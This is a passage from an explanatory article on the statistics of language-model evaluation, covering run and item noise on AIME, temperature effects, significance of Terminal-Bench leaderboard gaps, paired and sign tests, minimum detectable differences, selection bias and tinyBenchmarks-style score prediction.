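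If new problems are available, adding them lowers the standard error more than spending the same number of answers on repeated runs. Sixty problems run once give the same standard error as 30 problems run four times, with half as many answers. Running 480 different problems once would give a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 5.6 for 30 problems run 16 times. Even unlimited runs of the 30 problems would only match the standard error of 90 problems run once.

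Past AIME exams could supply hundreds more problems, but the exams aren't interchangeable. Abdin and colleagues tested models on exams from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between years, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. Older problems have also had more time to end up in training data.

The published standard deviations allow a rough check of how realistic Miller's evenly spread example is. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 51.5% on AIME 2025, so the total variance of a single answer is 0.515 × 0.485, or 0.25. The standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs implies a run variance of 30 × 0.058², or 0.10, per answer. Run noise is about 40% of the total, compared with two-thirds in the example. The share is about half for Phi-4-reasoning on the same problems, and about a third for the small DeepSeek starting model on AIME 2024.

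For these three models, the standard error that would remain after unlimited runs is between 6 and 7 points, a little higher than the 5.3 in the table. This calculation treats the problems as a random draw, so the true figure will be somewhat lower if the organisers balance easy and hard problems each year.

An evaluator can get the right standard error without knowing x. Miller recommends averaging the K results for each problem and then computing the standard error from the 30 averages, which includes both kinds of noise. Treating 480 answers to 30 problems as 480 independent items would wrongly give a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 5.6.

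Run noise can also be estimated on its own. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends computing the variance between runs separately for each question and averaging those variances. The more obvious estimate, the standard deviation of the K total scores, is very noisy when there are few runs. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, its variance was about 500 times that of Wang's estimate.

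### Why temperature zero is no cure

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should give the same answer every time. This appears to remove the variation between runs without extra computation.

Miller gives an example of what can go wrong at temperature zero, in which a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. Suppose again that its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if it was below. This removes the run noise but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. With 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points, the same as for one run at the normal temperature, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

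Wang found a similar trade-off in real results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short computer programs. When pairs of models were compared, run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances of being right in Miller's example range from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Reasoning models, by contrast, often score better at higher temperatures, where Hochlehnert and colleagues got their best accuracy. Abdin and colleagues note that developers recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 for such models, so a test at zero would measure them at a setting few people use.

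A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model outputs. Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between right and wrong. When they sent the requests one at a time, four still changed.

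Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable if nothing else in the system varies, but the score still comes from a single run, which may have been lucky. Wang calls the method brittle because it works only while the model stays exactly the same.

Some tests allow a better way to remove run noise. If a model answers with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability the model gave to the correct token as the score. Miller recommends this where possible, but it doesn't work for the AIME, where the answer comes at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

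### When the 30 problems are all that matters

An evaluator may object that item noise is irrelevant because the 30 items are all they care about, as in a regression test that re-checks last month's 30 bugs. Wang gives the examples of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are all public and a set of important open problems in mathematics, which nobody would complain was too small a sample.

In these cases Var(x) drops out of the formula and only run noise contributes to the standard error, as in the last column of the table above. Sixteen runs then give a standard error of 1.9 points. More runs can make it as small as the evaluator likes, and they are the right way to reduce it here because there are no other items to add.

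The conclusion is narrower, however. Suppose model A always solves the same 50 of 100 questions and model B always solves the same 52. There is no run noise, so B is certainly better on those 100 questions. Wang points out that B still isn't reliably better in general, since another 100 questions could easily reverse a lead of two.

People usually quote an AIME score as a measure of mathematical ability in general, so the uncertainty from which problems happened to be on the exam matters too. The figures that Abdin and colleagues and Hochlehnert and colleagues print beside their averages describe only the spread between runs. The small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8, so single runs typically scored about 5 points above or below the average. The average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points as an estimate of the model's accuracy on those 30 problems,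 but about 7 points as an estimate of its accuracy on problems of that kind in general.

### Which kind of noise is larger

Wang at Meta measured run noise and item noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests, and found that run noise is usually larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half that from run noise.

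This result differs from the AIME figures above, in which item noise was at least half of the total for all three models, because Wang studied the gap between two models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of the item noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Run noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' random draws are independent.

Repeated runs therefore help more in comparing two models than in estimating how well one model does. In the most favourable case Wang describes, a comparison of two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, item noise was about a sixth as large as run noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would then let an evaluator detect a difference about a quarter as large as with one answer per question.

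These results may not carry over fully to a test like the AIME. Wang's method for turning standard errors into significance tests assumes more than about 100 questions, and the AIME has 30. The data also all come from tests with right and wrong answers. The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on the models too. If two models have learned mathematics in very different ways, they will fail on different problems, and less of the item noise will cancel when their scores are compared.

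### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Many AIME scores appear in papers that claim a new training method works better, and training is random too. The seed changes the order of the examples and the practice answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, so training twice with the same method but different seeds gives two different models.

Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, distinguish training seeds, which produce different models, from evaluation seeds, which produce different answers from one model. They trained three models on mathematics with the same method, and the models scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Re-running the evaluation of a single model typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points. They estimate that scores vary roughly fifty times as much between training seeds as between evaluation seeds.

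The average of those three scores is 58%, with a standard error of about 14 points. Running each model's evaluation another hundred times would barely change the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only three trained models. One of the three did far worse than the others, so this may be an extreme case.

Xu and colleagues found smaller but still important differences between training runs on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. They sampled 128 answers to each problem, which kept the noise between evaluations very small. Repeated evaluations of the untrained Qwen3-8B all gave scores between 17.5% and 18.0%. They then trained the model with several methods, one of which uses the model's own solutions when they agree with the majority of its attempts. Three training runs with this method changed the AIME score by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A team that had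 trained only the first model would have reported an improvement, and repeating the evaluation would have given nearly the same score.

Learning from a stronger model's solutions gave gains of 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, so the conclusion was the same for each seed. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. Three are enough to reveal a method that raises scores with some seeds and lowers them with others, but too few to estimate a small average gain.

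Someone choosing a finished model can ignore training seeds, because that person will use one particular set of weights, but the seeds matter when the claim is about the training method.

Researchers usually report only one training run because each run takes so much computing time. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase from 17.5% to 27.9% on AIME 2024 after training a model to criticise its own reasoning as it goes. The paper used a single training seed because one full run took about five days on 16 processors. The starting model, which scored 17.5%, was the same small DeepSeek model that scored 28.7% when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it without any further training. The 11-point difference is probably because *Stepwise Think-Critique* limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed up to 32,768. Comparing the 27.9% from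 one paper with the 28.7% from the other would suggest that the training had achieved nothing, but both scores in *Stepwise Think-Critique* used the shorter limit, so the gain may be real under that limit.

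## Gaps of a few points between two systems: the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as building a program from its source code or fitting a statistical model. An agent here is a model together with a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the results. Stanford University and the Laude Institute released the benchmark in November 2025. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment, and tests check the container's final state. Agents attempt every task at least five times, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their success rate.

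Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks to the benchmark, lists 142 entries on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page. The top two scored 84.7% and 84.5%, and the tenth scored 77.3%. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for version 2.1, which repaired some of the 89 tasks, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first at 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable second at 83.1%. With five runs of each task, that lead is about one more successful run out of 445.

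In 2026 an independent analyst used the public records of 52,104 runs by 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to work out which gaps were larger than noise. The analyst used a bootstrap, resampling whole tasks with all their runs and recomputing the gap between two agents each time. If the agent with the higher score often changes from one resample to the next, chance could explain the gap.

The 26 agents form 325 pairs. Testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 16 false alarms if all the agents were equally good. The analyst therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the declared differences are false.

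The benchmark could not separate 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Across all 325 pairs of agents, only 23% could not be separated. The benchmark can therefore distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but usually not an agent from the one ranked just below it.

### Error bars that leave out the tasks

The leaderboard gives each score a 95% confidence interval, and the margins for the top ten are only 2 to 3 points. Wang criticises these intervals because they include run noise but not item noise.

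A rough calculation supports the criticism. The analyst found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between runs of the same task, so five runs of 89 tasks give about as much information as 106 to 148 independent items. For the leading score of 84.7%, variation between runs alone gives a margin of 1.5 to 2.4 points, a range that includes the 2.1 shown on the leaderboard. Adding the uncertainty from the choice of tasks raises the margin to 6 or 7 points.

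Snorkel AI comments that the top ten systems' intervals overlap heavily, but that the rank order is real. That order describes only the results on these 89 tasks. For most pairs of adjacent systems, another 89 tasks of the same kind could easily reverse the order.

Once some agents solve a task and others don't, or the same agent solves it only sometimes, the results vary by chance like any others, even if the task is too hard to solve by guessing. Some people defend small agent benchmarks by arguing that this difficulty makes each success mean more. Wang accepts that argument for a task that nobody expected a model to solve, where a single success is informative.

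Readers who care about only one kind of task have even fewer tasks to judge by. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 26 software engineering tasks and eight security tasks, and its makers rate 30 of its tasks as hard.

### Why a gap is noisier than a score

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 70%, and each takes its own test of 50 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. One system may be lucky while the other is unlucky, so the gap between them varies more than either score does. The variances of two independent scores add up, even though the scores are subtracted:

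standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This gives 9.2 points, so the margin of error is 18 points, compared with 13 for a single score. Two equally good systems could score 78% and 62%.

Checking whether error bars overlap is a common but wrong way to compare two scores, because the bars can overlap even when the difference is significant. Two bars of ±13 points overlap until the scores are about 25 points apart, but a difference of 18 points is enough for significance at the 5% level. If the bars are too short, as they are on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, they can also fail to overlap when the difference is not significant.

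Whether a gap is significant also depends on the number of questions. Miller gives the example of two hypothetical models that differ by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions and by 3.1 points on one with 164. Only the smaller gap is significant, because its interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the interval for the larger gap includes zero.

### Comparing the systems item by item

If both systems take the same 50 items, an evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one system's result from the other's on each item. Items that both systems solve or both fail contribute zero to the difference, which removes much of the noise caused by variation between items.

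For example, suppose system A solves 38 of 50 items and system B solves 34. They both solve 30 and both fail 8. A alone solves 8, and B alone solves 4. The gap is 8 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a margin of 17.5 points. The paired calculation uses the shares of items that only one system solved, q_A = 8/50 and q_B = 4/50:

standard error of the gap = √((q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²)/n)

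This is 6.8 points, and the margin is 13.4. Pairing narrows the interval by about a quarter without any more runs, but it still goes from −5 to +21 points.

Wang also finds, across his pairs of models, that the standard error of the paired gap is usually about the same as that of a single score when each question is answered once. An evaluator who has only two published scores from the same items can therefore use the single-score margin as a rough margin for the gap. On HumanEval's 164 problems, with scores around 50%, Wang estimates that a gap must be at least about 11 points to be significant without pairing, or 8 points with it. Averaging many answers to each problem as well as pairing reduces the minimum to between 2 and 4 points.

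A paired comparison requires the results for each item, not just the averages. Teams that publish a table of which system passed which task let other people check their claims.

### At least six items

With few items, the best test of a paired gap is the exact sign test, which needs only the items on which the systems differ. An item is a win for A if only A solved it, and a loss if only B did. If the systems were equally good, each of these items would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would give a result at least this lopsided in either direction. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 5%.

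If A has five wins and no losses, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, which isn't significant. With six wins and no losses, it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which is significant. A's lead must therefore be at least six items to be significant, and larger if A has any losses.

| Losses | Wins needed | Lead in items | Lead on 20 items | On 30 items | On 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 30 points | 20 points | 12 points |
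| 1 | 8 | 7 | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 45 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 45 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 33 | 20 |

In the example above, A had eight wins and four losses. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about two times in five (p = 0.39).

On the 26 software-engineering tasks in Terminal-Bench, with one run each, an agent would need a lead of at least 23 points. On the eight security tasks, it would have to win six and lose none, a lead of 75 points.

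Wang shows that the sign test, the bootstrap and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer on large tests. A shortcut is to divide wins minus losses by the square root of wins plus losses, and to call the result significant if it is above 1.96. This is too lenient when the two systems differ on only a few items. For example, four wins and no losses give 4/√4 = 2, which counts as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.125.

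When each system has run several times on every item, its score on an item is an average, such as 3 out of 5. The evaluator can subtract one system's average from the other's on each item and compute a t interval from the differences, rather than count runs on the same item as separate wins and losses.

### The smallest gap a test can find

The sign test judges a result that has already come in. Before running the test, an evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Miller gives this formula for a paired comparison:

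δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real gap at 80%. Here n is the number of items, K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item, and σ² is the run noise of each system. The term ω² measures how much the gap in the systems' chances of success varies from item to item. It is zero if A is better than B by the same amount on every item, and large if they are good at different things.

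The 0.84 is there because a test would detect a true gap exactly at the significance threshold only half the time. The observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

Miller's example values are ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for each system. Applied to tests of different sizes, they give these minimum detectable differences:

| Items | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
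| 20 | 42 points | 26 points | 21 points |
| 30 | 34 | 22 | 17 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| 89 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With 50 items and one run each, one system has to be 26 points better than the other for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The figures for 20 and 30 items are approximate because the formula relies on the bell curve.

Miller advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on his calculation that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, which assumes no run noise. With one run per question and his own value for σ², detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 questions.

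His example also contains a small error. It gives each model's scores a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. The correction lowers the required number of items from 969 to 727. For 50 items, the 26-point figure doesn't change and the 13-point figure falls to 11, so a small test still cannot detect a small gap.

A thousand tasks like those in Terminal-Bench would be extremely expensive to build, and not everyone needs to detect a 3-point gap. The advice makes sense for a public benchmark that people will use to rank the best models. A team that would switch systems only for a 25-point improvement can use 50 items.

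Two versions of one system are also easier to compare than two unrelated systems, because they tend to succeed on the same items, which makes ω² small. If ω² were zero, ten runs on 50 items would reduce the minimum detectable difference to about 7 points. But a change to the prompt may help with one kind of task and hurt with another, so it isn't safe to assume that ω² is zero.

### Winners look better than they are

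A significant result from a small test usually exaggerates the gap. Suppose A is really 5 points better than B, and the test has 50 items, one run each and a standard error of 9.4 points, as in Miller's example. Only an observed gap of more than 18.5 points is significant. The test will miss the difference 92% of the time, and any significant gap will be at least 3.7 times the real one.

The significant gaps in this example average about 23 points in size, and about one in 13 of them wrongly shows B ahead. If the true gap were 26 points, a significant result would overstate it by only about 12%. Exaggeration is therefore worst when the test is too small to measure the true gap reliably.

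If ten teams each test a slightly helpful method on 50 items and only those with significant results publish, the published gains will all be far larger than the real ones, even though no team did anything wrong.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants exaggerates gains in the same way, even without a significance test. Suppose a developer writes ten prompts that all have a true success rate of 50% and tests each on 50 items. If the results are independent, each score has a standard error of 7.1 points, and the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore score about 61% on average, an apparent gain of 11 points even though the prompts are equally good.

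Testing all ten prompts on the same 50 items helps a little, because a lucky choice of items raises all their scores alike. If the prompts differ only by random variation between runs, and item difficulty is evenly spread, the winner's score is still about 9 points too high.

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 48 hours to improve the standard harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agents could try out their changes on 36 of the tasks, and the researchers kept the other 53 for a final test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a harness that gained 16.7 points (six tasks) on the first set but only 1.9 points (one task) on the final test.

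Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the 36 tasks. Lucky scores among the many versions the agent tried would have the same effect, and the two can't be told apart from these results. Either way, the score on the 36 tasks was a poor guide to the real improvement.

The researchers' own system, Arbor, gained 13.9 points on the 36 tasks and 7.5 on the other 53. They report this as a better result than Claude Code's. But Arbor finished with 41 of the 53 tasks and Claude Code with 38, and a lead of three tasks can't reach significance on the sign test. Arbor also checked its candidates on the 53 tasks before adopting them, so those tasks were not a completely fresh test for it. The broader evidence for Arbor is stronger, since it had the best final score on all six research problems the researchers tried.

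The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and measure its score on another. Splitting 50 items in half leaves only 25 for each purpose, so it's better to write new items for the final measurement if possible.

### Differences that more tasks won't remove

A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct for testing the two systems under different conditions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different settings for computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting shut down any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the most generous had no limit.

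The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit, a difference significant at the 1% level. All the runs used the same model and tasks, so most of the noise from the choice of tasks cancelled out. This is probably why 89 tasks were enough to detect such a small gap.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Crashes and other infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources.

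In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, which describes how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models avoid this problem by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A change in the memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, and adding more tasks of this kind would only measure that advantage more precisely.

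The effect was smaller on SWE-bench's software problems, where giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier at some hours, but they didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Three points is a reasonable allowance for differences in infrastructure, but it's too low as a general threshold for Terminal-Bench. In its post, Anthropic puts ordinary confidence intervals at 1 to 2 points, which can't include the noise from having only 89 tasks. Even with identical computers, most gaps of 5 points would remain uncertain.

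The harness can affect scores more than the memory limit does. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and harness. The independent analyst found that Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses, Claude Haiku 4.5's spanned 22 points across two, and Gemini 3 Pro's spanned only 4 points across four. These spans include some noise, but the larger ones are much larger than the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard. A company choosing between the second- and third-ranked entries may gain more by trying another harness than by picking the better of the two.

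Faulty tasks are another source of error. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and their repairs became version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, so comparing one agent's score on version 2.0 with another's on 2.1 would be badly misleading. The ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the versions. For 19 agents, that is consistent with a typical move of one or two places, so agents with adjacent ranks may well have swapped places.

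### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Small random differences can grow over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, or 60,000 runs in total.

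Even with 500 problems, the highest and lowest of ten scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. If a paper reports a 2-point improvement from one run of each system, the difference may be due entirely to chance.

In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same problem twice at a temperature of zero. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical, and then the wording diverged slightly. In one run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. Across the agents studied, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

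Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement. At a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine. Two runs are enough to detect a 5-point improvement, and one is enough for a 10-point one.

These numbers apply to 500 problems. On 50 problems of the same kind, run noise would be √10 times as large, or about 4.7 points. Detecting a 10-point improvement would take 4 runs of each system, a 5-point improvement would take 15 runs, and a 2-point improvement would take 89. The calculation leaves out item noise, so its conclusions hold only for those 50 problems.

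Scores in the same data also depend on the harness and the temperature, and unlike chance variation, these effects would not shrink with more problems. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with one harness and 34.9% with the other. DeepSWE-preview, using the same harness both times, solved 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero.

Which system is better can also depend on how people will use it. Wang imagines a model that has a 10% chance of solving any question on each attempt, and another that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average score. But if a reliable program can check the answers and the user can make many attempts, the first model will eventually solve everything. An evaluator has to decide which use the comparison is about before looking at the scores.

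### Is the higher score still the best guess?

A manager who has to choose a system today might object that statistical significance doesn't matter for the choice. If A scored 76% and B scored 68%, A is more likely to be the better system, whatever the p-value. Ignoring the result would mean choosing at random.

This is right about the choice. In the 50-item example, if every possible gap was equally plausible before the test, the probability that A is better is about 88%. When the two systems cost the same and the decision is easy to reverse, choosing A makes sense, because little is lost if A is slightly worse.

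The 8-point gap is a much poorer estimate of how much better A is. Suppose the systems are two versions of a prompt, and past experience suggests that true differences between versions are usually small, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. Combining this with the test result gives a best estimate of about 1.3 points in A's favour, and the probability that A is better falls to 68%. Most of the 8-point gap is probably noise, because true gaps that large are rare and the test is imprecise.

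This test therefore doesn't justify paying twice as much for A or spending three months moving to it. The case for choosing A is even weaker if it was the top scorer among ten candidates. A 68% or 88% probability is also not enough to support a company's advertising claim that A is the better system.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equal either. The analyst of the Terminal-Bench data called such pairs "statistically equivalent", but the test showed only that the data couldn't separate them. In the 50-item example, A could be 20 points better or 5 points worse. A team that wants to replace a system with a cheaper one should decide how large a loss it could accept and check whether the whole interval lies above that limit, which it often won't with 50 items.

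When two systems score about the same, it is sensible to choose between them on cost. Terminal-Bench reports that on version 3.0, a harder set of 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 40% cheaper. The 0.6-point gap is almost no evidence of which system is better, but a buyer can be fairly sure about the difference in price.

### When a small test is enough

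Small tests can detect large differences. If a repair lets an agent solve 12 more of 30 items while still solving all those it solved before, the p-value is 0.0005, so 30 items are enough to show that the repair worked. Changes this large are common early in development.

Large differences between finished systems are also easy to detect. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol was 29 points ahead of GLM 5.2, which scored 5.1%. A random 30 of those tasks, run once by each system, would show a significant difference about four times in five, even if the two systems' results were uncorrelated across tasks.

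Harder tasks can widen a gap enough to detect it. Fable 5 was 4.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 12.7 points ahead on version 3.0. By Wang's rule of thumb, the margin with one run per model would be about 8 points on version 2.1 and 10 on version 3.0, so only the gap on version 3.0 exceeds it. When two models both solve around 80% of the tasks, many of the tasks are too easy to show a difference. The harder tasks still didn't separate Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.6 Terra, which were within half a point of each other on both versions.

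## Whether well-chosen items can replace many: tinyBenchmarks and its critics

MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's score on all of them from its answers to 100. With 100 random questions, the margin of error would be about 10 points at a score of 50%. The paper's estimates were usually much closer than that because it used public results from hundreds of earlier models that had answered every question.

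### How the prediction works

The method uses item response theory, which also underlies exams such as the SAT. The theory describes each item by a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In a simple version, a model with ability θ solves the item with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model one unit below it has a 27% chance. If a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models much better.

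Polo and colleagues described each model by several abilities instead of one, since questions call on different skills. They estimated the numbers describing each question from the results of about 300 models, three quarters of the 395 they had collected from a public leaderboard. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and picked the question nearest the centre of each group. Each chosen question counts in proportion to the size of its group, so one that represents 280 questions makes up 2% of the score.

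A new model answers only the 100 chosen questions. Its answers give an estimate of its abilities, and the formula turns that estimate into a predicted chance of solving each of the other 13,900. The final score estimate combines these predictions with the weighted score on the 100 questions.

Across four benchmarks, 100 chosen items per dataset gave an average error of about 2 points. On MMLU the average was 1.9 points for models released in the three weeks up to 18 January 2024, and nearly all the errors were below 4 points in a random group of 99 models. At a score near 50%, 100 random items would give an average error of about 4 points, so the chosen items were roughly as accurate as 400 random ones. These figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024.

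### Why prediction narrows the margin

Suppose an evaluator runs a new model on 50 randomly chosen items from a 5,000-item benchmark and uses earlier models' results to predict its result on every item. The predictions average 74% over the whole benchmark and 70% on the 50 items, but the model scores 64% on those 50. The predictions were 6 points too high on the 50 tested items, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 74 − 6 = 68%.

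The 64% was partly bad luck, because the 50 items happened to be harder than average. The predictions show this, and the correction adjusts for it. The remaining chance error comes from the part of the results that the predictions got wrong. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance between items, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − R²).

| R² | Margin with 50 items at a score of 50% | Random items needed for the same margin |
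|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±14 points | 50 |
| 0.25 | ±12 | 67 |
| 0.5 | ±10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | ±7 | 200 |

An R² of 0.75 is hard to reach when a model's answers vary randomly from run to run, because that variation can't be predicted. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is evenly spread, it makes up two-thirds of the variance of a single answer. Even perfect knowledge of the model's chance of answering each item correctly would give an R² of only a third, and a margin of error of 11 points.

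### Models better than the earlier ones

Evaluators most want to know about new models, which are often better than the models that supplied the earlier results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They first split the models at random, so the new models resembled the earlier ones. They then made the task harder by treating the worst half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones.

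The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks' method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Best regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random items with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, the best method searched 10,000 random sets of items for a good one, then used regression to predict the full score from the results on that set. Regression on a single random set did almost as well, with an error of 2.9 points, so choosing items carefully mattered less than how the evaluator estimated the full score from the answers.

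The same regression was off by almost 13 points for better models. It had been fitted to weak models' answers and full scores, and regressions of this kind tend to pull predictions for unusual cases towards the scores they were fitted to. Using 200 items barely helped, because most of the error was systematic.

The last method in the table, which makes the correction described above, was the only one that beat the plain average for better models. It gained 30% for similar models and 13% for better ones, which corresponds to R² values of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. If the predictions are poor, the correction cancels their error on average, so the evaluator loses little by using this method.

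For similar models, Zhang and colleagues found an average error of 2.7 points for the best regression with 50 items and 3.3 points for a plain average of 100 random items. This contradicts their claim that a plain average of twice as many random items beats every method, even for similar models. The claim does hold for better models.

Polo and colleagues had found that their method still worked on the newest models. The two results are compatible, because their newest models were only weeks or months newer than the rest, while the two groups in the other test differed widely in ability. Real releases probably fall somewhere between these cases. With 100 items, the size it was designed for, tinyBenchmarks' method had an error of 3.4 points on the better models, compared with 3.1 for random items, so it had lost its advantage but was only slightly worse. Polo and colleagues had warned that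 a rapid increase in capabilities could cause such errors, and they advised updating the chosen items regularly.

### Newer methods

Later work has improved the predictions and relaxed some of the requirements. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports smaller errors from a more flexible regression, and a further gain from choosing informative questions that don't repeat one another, except when there was very little data to learn from. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) can use stored answers from earlier models even when those models answered different questions, and reports tests at several sizes, including one and eight questions per task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks from scores on others, and estimates how reliable each prediction is.

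As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, an adaptive test repeatedly picks the item that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate, and stops when the standard error is small enough. An item's information is a² × P(1 − P), where a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones and P is the model's chance of solving it. An item with a 50% chance gives about as much information as five items with a 95% chance and the same a.

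All of these methods rely on earlier models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, concludes that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from old ones. The survey cites Zhang and colleagues for this, so its conclusion isn't independent confirmation.

### Borrowing from other topics

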